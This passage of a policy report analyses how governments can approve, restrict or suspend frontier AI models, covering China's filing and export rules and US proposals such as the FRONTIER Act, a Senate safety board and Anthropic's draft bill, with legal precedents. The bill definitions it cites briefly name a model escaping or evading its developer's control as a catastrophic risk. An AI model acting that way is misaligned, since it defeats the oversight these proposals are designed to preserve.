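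Officials have a strong reason to avoid the word "licence". The Measures are ministry rules, and Chinese ministries cannot create a new licence through their own rules. Creating one generally takes a law or a State Council regulation. If a court decided that the filing was a licence, the CAC would have to explain its refusals and might also have to show that it had the power to require filings.

On paper, a refused company can apply for administrative reconsideration within 60 days. The CAC hears the application if it made the decision. The company can then go to court or to the State Council, or it can skip reconsideration and sue within six months. But a court might accept that a filing is not a reviewable decision, and the CAC's status as both a government agency and a Communist Party office would further complicate the case.

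A company may also not receive a clear refusal that it could challenge. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. A company that can't wait can build its product on a model that the CAC has already accepted and register the product locally, which is quicker but makes the company dependent on another developer.

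### What the filing controls

The best argument for the Chinese system is that companies know where to apply and what tests to prepare for. The public can also see which services the CAC has accepted. In 2026, American developers had neither a published framework nor a list of reviewed models. Local registration is also useful because a small company with a simple app does not have to repeat all the work the model's developer has done.

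The most serious criticism is that the filing is partly political censorship. CSET notes in its translation of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A chatbot could therefore fail a safety test for accurately describing a banned subject.

The tests also focus on what a model says. The 31 risks do not specifically include the dangers that most concern American and European regulators: skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. A model as good at hacking as Mythos might pass if it gave acceptable answers.

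The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, made a related criticism on 6 December 2026, when it reported on inspections of filed and registered services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The bureau said that most operators focused on reducing wrong outputs and neglected other controls, and that a filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. The inspectors may have chosen companies they already suspected, but the result still casts doubt on self-assessment.

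### Export controls on AI technology

The filing covers services for the public in mainland China. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed banning exports of six AI technologies and requiring licences to export another 17, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The banned group includes models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category, and AI that generates malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

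ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October, while four had passed the parameter threshold. A developer could design a model to stay below the two-trillion-parameter threshold. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply, because the draft does not name a ranking and a model could qualify on usage or training efficiency alone.

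Under China's existing procedure for restricted technology, a company applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the trade aspects while the science and technology department reviews the technical ones. They have 30 working days to decide. The draft would add AI to the list of restricted technologies, so the same departments would presumably handle it. Because this procedure is explicitly a licence, a developer refused permission to export a model would have a stronger claim to written reasons than one refused permission to launch it in China.

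The list is still a draft, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list applies. Companies must register on the Commerce Ministry's online system before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The duty also covers exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must work out for themselves whether the duty covers them. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and foreign licensing by 23 October, a week after the announcement, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

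The restrictions would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers, according to the commerce ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the model would stay in China, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. Open-source releases and installations in a Chinese company's own overseas cloud would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says it would issue almost as soon as a company reports the export.

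For most open models, the proposal would therefore work more like a filing than a licence. But the ministry would learn about each release beforehand, and it could later stop granting some licences automatically. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

### Instructions about foreign chips

Chinese officials have controlled purchases of foreign AI chips much less formally. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported that officials had issued guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

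Chinese officials often use "window guidance", telling companies what to do without issuing a public rule. This let them move easily from advising companies against buying Nvidia's H200 to allowing some imports case by case.

Officials can argue that this flexibility helps in trade talks and creates demand for Huawei's chips. But a company planning a data centre around foreign chips has no published criteria to rely on. If officials tell it to cancel an order, it may have no written decision to challenge, and it will still need the CAC to accept its next public model.

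## One official, a board or a judge: who should hold the power

Members of Congress spent the second half of 2026 arguing over who should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. In June, the Commerce Secretary, acting alone under a law meant for exports, made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. A House bill would give the Secretary an emergency power written for AI. Senator Mark Warner proposed a safety board, and Anthropic drafted a bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

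### An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with two colleagues from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold California uses.

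Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development of a frontier model, its release or the developer's own use of it. The Secretary could limit the restriction to certain users or uses, or lift it for a version with a particular safeguard.

The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

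"Imminent" means only "present or impending", and the bill sets no minimum probability. A Secretary who saw a one-in-a-hundred chance of a deadly attack next month would have to decide whether that was enough.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk was too imminent to wait. If the developer contested the order and both sides used all the time allowed, the case would run as follows.

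| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

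A developer could shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing on the first day. If the Secretary then ruled on day 31, the order would lapse a week later. The Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Officials should bear this burden, since they want to stop the product. But the Secretary would run the hearing, or choose the officer who runs it, and would then decide whether the Secretary's own evidence was adequate.

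A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it indefinitely, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and report to Congress twice a year on the use of the power. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who broke one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

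No judge could review a provisional order before the final one, unless the developer claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, whose decision could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The judge would have to set a timetable within ten days of the filing and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge decided otherwise.

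The Fable shutdown lasted 18 days. If a Secretary used the new power in the same way, the shutdown could end before an ordinary claim reached a judge. Under that power, Anthropic would at least have received a written basis for the order and a list of conditions for lifting it.

The Secretary would hold this power alone. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and have to consult them, but they could not block an order. The bill would also forbid everyone else in the federal government, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls section 8 the "exclusive means" of doing so.

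That rule may be easy to avoid. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter to Anthropic, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and use the export regulations instead. But the bill covers actions that officials take "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one. The developer would need evidence of the officials' actual reasons, and in June officials gave several explanations.

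### A board with early access

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted officials to see a model before the public does. In a Reuters interview, *'I'm not a doomer'*, he criticised a rival Senate bill for focusing on reports made after something has gone wrong. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said.

Warner's first attempt was the Secure AI Act (S.5061), introduced in July. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but the agency could not block the release or require safeguards, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill's text (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) also provides for an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" and defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no compute threshold. A model counts if it performs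 well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or if somebody could modify it to do so. The definition would cover a small but dangerous model, though a developer might struggle to tell whether its model qualified.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. The July bill allowed less than half that time. The President's voluntary scheme allows 30 days, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

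Longer access helps only if testers can use it and someone can act on what they find. A board that found a serious problem on day 40 would need the power to delay the release, or an official who had that power and was willing to use it. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer to agree to a delay.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026), citing Warner's office, reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. His objection is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote on a board, because no other senator had to take a position. Cruz was also negotiating a different AI bill at the time.

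### A judge's order

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, and the company confirmed that it had been showing it to lawmakers. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. This would apply even if the department had concluded that the danger was imminent. No other agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

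The judge could grant the request only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports the complaint that these thresholds are high, which is true, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The Act's list of dangers is somewhat longer because it includes chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. The two bills differ mainly in who decides whether the danger exists.

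*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right about speed. In June, Commerce used a letter to take two models away from every customer in one evening, and under the draft it would first have had to persuade a judge. But nobody knows whether that letter was lawful, so the draft would make the power slower to use but legally secure.

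Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the intention was for the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Zvi reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

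Zvi's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in the post, thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he saw a reason to limit the shutdown power, which he considered one of the easiest provisions for a President who dislikes a particular AI company to abuse. Both can be right, since Anthropic had an obvious interest in making shutdowns harder, and its experience in June was also good evidence that officials can misuse such a power.

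*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company soon promised changes. These include reconsidering the harm thresholds and taking a clearer approach to blocking models, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as early and private.

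### Other bills and the next Congress

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would give both an official and a court a role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

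The negotiators had published no text when the Senate talks on AI safety stalled at the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Two other senators made opposite proposals. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the developer, not the government. Rand Paul blocked the bill on 16 September by objecting to unanimous consent (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Leaving the switch with the company avoids political abuse, but a developer that doubts the danger or fears losing customers may not use it. Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*,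 2026). The department would again put one political appointee in charge, though one responsible for no other industry.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Associated Press describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring expects a push for frontier-model rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

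### How much speed each design gives up

A single official, such as the Secretary, can act fastest because no one else has to agree. Speed matters if attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals, but much less if nobody outside the company has used the model yet, because a few days' delay would only cost the company some revenue.

A court can also act quickly. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours and, in urgent cases, without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. The main difficulty is evidence, because Commerce would have to put together a case that a judge with no technical background could follow. In June it apparently gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. If officials cannot explain in writing why a model is about to cause a catastrophe,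 the judge may be right to refuse the order.

American surveillance law offers a way to combine fast action by an official with review by a judge. Investigators normally need an order from a special court before they can wiretap a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap immediately, but must apply to the court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let the Secretary suspend a model at once, with the order lapsing after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. This would cut the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review to seven, and the government could still act just as quickly at the start.

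A board is the slowest of the three if its members have to meet, read the evidence and vote. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much better a group decides.

### When five votes are better than one

Suppose a board has five members, and each correctly judges 70% of the time whether a model is dangerous enough to suspend. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is the sum of three cases:

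- All five are right: 0.7^5 = 16.8%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 = 36.0%
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 = 30.9%

If five board members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785, and it is the main mathematical reason to prefer a board.

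The gain depends on the members making independent mistakes. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member, and four of the salaries are wasted. This is a serious problem for AI, because the members would probably read the same government test report and developer documents. If the report omits a dangerous ability, all five are likely to miss it. If their mistakes were shared in half of all cases and independent in the other half, the majority would be right about 77% of the time, which is roughly half the gain from full independence.

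The same arithmetic makes a badly chosen board less accurate than its individual members. If members vote independently but each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they all overestimate what the tests can detect, the majority is right just 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

Vacancies can also cause tied votes. If a five-member board has one empty seat and each remaining member is right 70% of the time, the four would split evenly in about 26% of cases. If a suspension needs a majority, a tie leaves the model on sale.

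The comparison also assumes that one official is no better than one board member. A Secretary whose staff ran good tests and argued about the results could well be right 84% of the time. Much of the benefit of a board comes from hearing people who disagree, and an official can hear them without giving them votes.

Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a model can help a novice make a virus. It does not apply to the question of how much risk the public should accept in return for a better medical assistant. The justification for voting on that question is that several people with different values should share the choice.

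### Drug approvals

When a new drug raises difficult questions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put them to a committee of outside specialists, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. An FDA official then makes the decision and is not bound by the vote.

FDA officials usually follow the recommendations of the agency's advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from them 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more cautious than the committee.

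*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found a lower rate of disagreement, 12%, for drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported, but withheld approval after only 67% of the votes against a drug. The studies cover different years and meetings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but in both, the official and the experts agreed in roughly four out of five cases or more.

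These rates do not show who was right when the FDA and its committees disagreed. The rates also cover only the applications that the FDA chose to send to a committee, which tend to be the hard ones.

The best-known disagreement was over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020 no committee member voted that the trial evidence showed the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, using a faster route that relies on indirect signs of benefit, and three committee members resigned in protest. Because the vote was public, doctors and insurers knew the experts had been unconvinced, and many refused to prescribe or pay for the drug. Its maker discontinued it in 2024.

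A similar committee would fit the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order at once, and specialists would then have several weeks to examine the evidence and vote before the final order. A Secretary who ignored a vote of nine to one would have to explain that decision to Congress. But the specialists would need to see classified tests, so the public might learn the vote count without learning the reasons for it.

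### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest American precedent for a safety board with real power. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Nobody can build or run a commercial reactor without its licence.

Staff review takes up most of the time needed to license a reactor, though critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members for the delay. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2011, and the commissioners approved the reactors in February 2012. The commissioners' part took about six months out of nearly four years. A single administrator would have had to wait for the same evaluation.

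The vote was four to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licence did not require the company to make the safety changes that followed the Fukushima accident. If one official had decided alone, the public might never have learned that a senior regulator thought the conditions were too weak.

Boards do badly in emergencies, as the United States learned with its Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator. President Carter kept the commission, but his 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chairman sole charge of emergencies at particular plants. The full commission still decides licences and general policy. An AI board could divide its work in the same way. The chair could suspend a model immediately, and the full board would decide within a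 few weeks whether to keep it suspended.

An independent commission can still be too lenient with the industry it regulates. In autumn 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks in the reactor lid of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for inspection. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the delay. AI regulators would face similar pressure, because a suspension could cost a developer far more per day than a reactor earns.

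The commission's record on consistency is better. Staggered terms mean that a new President normally replaces the members one at a time, and each decision sets a precedent that the next commission must give reasons for departing from. Published opinions and a common appeals court also help keep judges consistent, though a case in the Washington district court could go to any of more than a dozen judges. A Commerce Secretary or a successor can change policy overnight.

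### Waivers by Chief AI Officers

The US government already lets single officials make a milder kind of deployment decision about the AI it uses itself. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, requires federal agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

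Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. To do so, the officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Suppose a benefits agency has not finished testing software that flags suspicious claims but wants to start using it. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the testing requirement on the ground that a backlog was preventing urgent payments. The officer would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and review the waiver every year. A claimant whose payment the software stopped would have no part in the decision to waive testing.

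The power to waive safeguards is narrow, and centralised reporting helps OMB spot an agency that grants too many waivers. But the White House described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and the same official now both promotes AI and excuses it from safeguards. Requiring a second signature from someone whose job is not to speed up adoption would be a simple correction, though a five-member board for every fraud detector would be excessive.

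### Whether a board can be independent

The usual reason for giving the power to a board is that a President cannot easily pressure it. This independence has depended on removal protection, a rule that the President may dismiss a member only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was not purely executive.

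In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming any such cause. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered that she be reinstated. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three in September 2025 to keep her out of office while it considered the case. It also agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether a court may reinstate a dismissed official at all. When the justices heard argument in December 2025, most seemed sympathetic to the President.

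Anyone designing an AI board therefore has to plan for members whom the President can dismiss at will. The Court is unlikely to make an exception for an agency that licenses or suspends products, because such an agency uses a good deal of executive power. President Trump already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

A board would still have some advantages without removal protection. The President would have to dismiss several people in public to change a vote, and their recorded votes would show why. A limit on members from one party would at least keep a potential dissenter on the board, unless the President left that seat empty. Empty seats can also stop a board from acting. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and too few were left for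 a quorum. An AI board without a quorum could not suspend anything, so the statute should name an official who can act when the board can't.

Judges are in a much stronger position because only Congress can remove them, through impeachment. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's disputes with the government. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. In August a federal judge found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

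However, an appeals court upheld a separate designation that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems, Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The mixed results suggest that the courts were weighing each legal claim and not simply siding with one party. But the permanent ruling came about six months after the President's instruction, which is several product cycles for some AI companies. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's review before a suspension, so this kind of delay would protect the developer.

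A judge can review a suspension only if officials ask for one. If the President wanted to shield a favoured developer, the Secretary could choose never to apply to the court, and the draft would stop every other agency from acting. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because only the Secretary can issue an order. Evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, to the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act and to Commerce under Anthropic's proposal, but neither proposal specifies what happens if nobody acts on the warning. It would be harder for the Secretary to do nothing if a board could open a case on its own, or if the Secretary had to answer each warning in writing and send the answer to Congress.

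## Reasons, notice and hearings

When an official, a board or a judge stops a model, its developer will want to know why and have a chance to reply. American law often requires the government to provide both, even when national security is at stake, but judges disagree about how soon it must do so. In 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk without first hearing from the company.

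### What they achieve and what they cost

Officials who have to write down their reasons may notice a gap in the evidence before they act. A hearing gives them facts that only the company has. For example, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch off its model Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, and could have explained this in a short letter if asked.

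Hearings also make decisions seem fairer. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target. Students who could comment before the experimenters set the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it made no difference, still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. This is a little worrying, because it suggests officials can make a bad decision more acceptable by holding a hearing that cannot change it.

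Written reasons matter most when a decision is challenged in court. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have had to assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with a better explanation.

The main drawbacks of these procedures are delay and the disclosure of sensitive information. A dangerous model stays available while its developer prepares a reply, unless officials suspend it first. Fully explaining why officials fear a model could also help people misuse it. Officials can also meet a duty to give reasons without explaining their decision. Before designating Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had to find that no milder measure would work. He signed statements that repeated the statute's wording and did not discuss any milder measure.

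### Weighing the interests: Mathews v. Eldridge

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to determine what process is due. The government had reviewed George Eldridge's medical reports, stopped his disability benefits, and only then offered him a full hearing.

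The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, medical reports were fairly reliable, and he could reply in writing before the payments stopped and recover the money if he later won. In 1970, by contrast, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

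A company must first show that it has a protected interest. A developer whose model is on sale has contracts and paying customers, but one waiting for its first approval may have only a hope of getting it, depending on the statute. If the statute provides that officials "shall" approve any model that passes certain tests, a developer whose model passes has a strong claim to approval. The claim is much weaker if officials merely "may" approve it. Mark and Scher think due process poses little threat to AI licensing, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

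Suppose the Commerce Department suspends a popular model because a researcher has found a jailbreak. The developer has a strong interest because customers may leave for good and the company, unlike Eldridge, probably cannot recover its losses.

Officials also run a substantial risk of making a mistake if they rely on one researcher's report. The developer can test within hours whether the jailbreak works and whether weaker models can do the same things. A written reply from the developer would therefore be very useful, but an oral hearing with witnesses might add little.

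The government's interest depends on whether an attack is likely soon, because reading a developer's reply takes little effort but waiting for it could be disastrous. A court would probably require officials to give the developer notice and a chance to reply briefly in writing before the suspension, unless they could explain why even a day or two was too long to wait.

Some invented figures show how the three factors interact. Suppose 30% of suspensions ordered without a hearing are wrongful, and a three-day hearing would reduce this to 10%. Suppose also that a wrongful suspension costs the developer $20 million a day for 18 days, or $360 million, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of enabling an attack that does $1 billion in damage.

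- Average benefit of a hearing: 20% × $360 million = $72 million
- Average cost of leaving the model on sale until it ends: 70% × 3 × 1% × $1 billion = $21 million

The hearing is worth more than the delay costs. But if the daily chance of an attack were 5%, waiting for the hearing would cost $105 million, and officials should not wait.

Officials could also suspend the model immediately and hold the hearing over the next three days. In the 20% of cases where the hearing cleared the model, the developer would lose $60 million, an average of $12 million across all cases. Suspending first would therefore cost less than waiting, which costs $21 million, and would still keep most of the hearing's benefit. On these figures, suspending first is better whenever the daily chance of an attack is above about 0.6%.

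Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. The calculation also assumes that officials are as open to persuasion after a suspension as before it, which is doubtful if they have already announced that the model is dangerous.

### Seeing the evidence: Ralls v. CFIUS

A company can make little use of a chance to reply if it does not know what evidence it has to answer. In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, close to a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

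Ralls had given the committee information and answered its questions, but nobody had told it what evidence the government was relying on. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this violated due process. Before losing its property, Ralls should have received notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but it had no right to see classified evidence.

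In *Ralls*, the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a purchase, but the judges decided that they could still review how he had reached it. The ruling is important for AI because the export-control statute also bars most judicial review. Anthropic, which got only verbal evidence of a jailbreak in June, could have cited *Ralls* to argue for unclassified evidence in writing.

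*Ralls* is less useful to a chipmaker whose export application BIS refuses, because Ralls already owned its wind farms, while courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A foreign buyer may also lack constitutional rights if it has no presence in the United States.

Ralls won its case but did not get its wind farms back. The court sent the case back for a fairer procedure, in which the government could have reached the same decision. The parties settled in 2015.

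### Licences that affect speech

The Constitution requires stronger safeguards when people need official permission to speak. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state prosecuted him, although it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the scheme because a film could stay banned for a long time before a judge reviewed the ban.

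The Court held that, within a short, fixed period, a censor must either allow the film or go to court to stop it. The government has to prove that the film is unprotected. Any ban before the court's ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come quickly.

In 1988 the Court struck down an Ohio city's permit rule for newspaper racks because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason. In a 1990 case about sex businesses in Dallas, the leading opinion required a prompt decision and access to a court, but did not require the city to start the lawsuit. In 2002 the Court held that a permit rule for events in Chicago's parks needed only clear standards and access to a court, because the rule applied regardless of what speakers said.

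Anthropic's draft bill would come closest to the *Freedman* procedure, since the government would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to sue, and might have to wait 45 days before bringing an ordinary claim. These requirements are acceptable if a court regards a model as a product, but much harder to defend if it regards the suspension as a ban on speech.

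The informal restriction on GPT-5.6 would be even harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices listing books it considered objectionable, and police officers had followed up with visits. The commission argued that it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship without any safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that the government's request in June was similar, though it would have had to show that officials had pressured it and not just persuaded it.

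Mark and Scher consider a ban on publishing AI research a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Limits on releasing a model's weights or giving customers access to it would be an "administrative prior restraint", which Mark and Scher expect courts to allow if the procedure is sound. A government that believed a new training method was dangerous would therefore find it much easier to stop a company from selling the resulting model than to stop a scientist from publishing the method.

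### Whether a model is speech

All of this depends on whether restricting a model affects speech. Mark and Scher give different answers for a model's algorithms, weights and outputs.

The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program, Snuffle. Bernstein had described the program in a paper and written it as source code, the version programmers read. He argued that the licence requirement stopped him from teaching Snuffle and discussing it at conferences. The judges who ruled for him accepted that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The appeals court withdrew its opinion, so no other court has to follow it.

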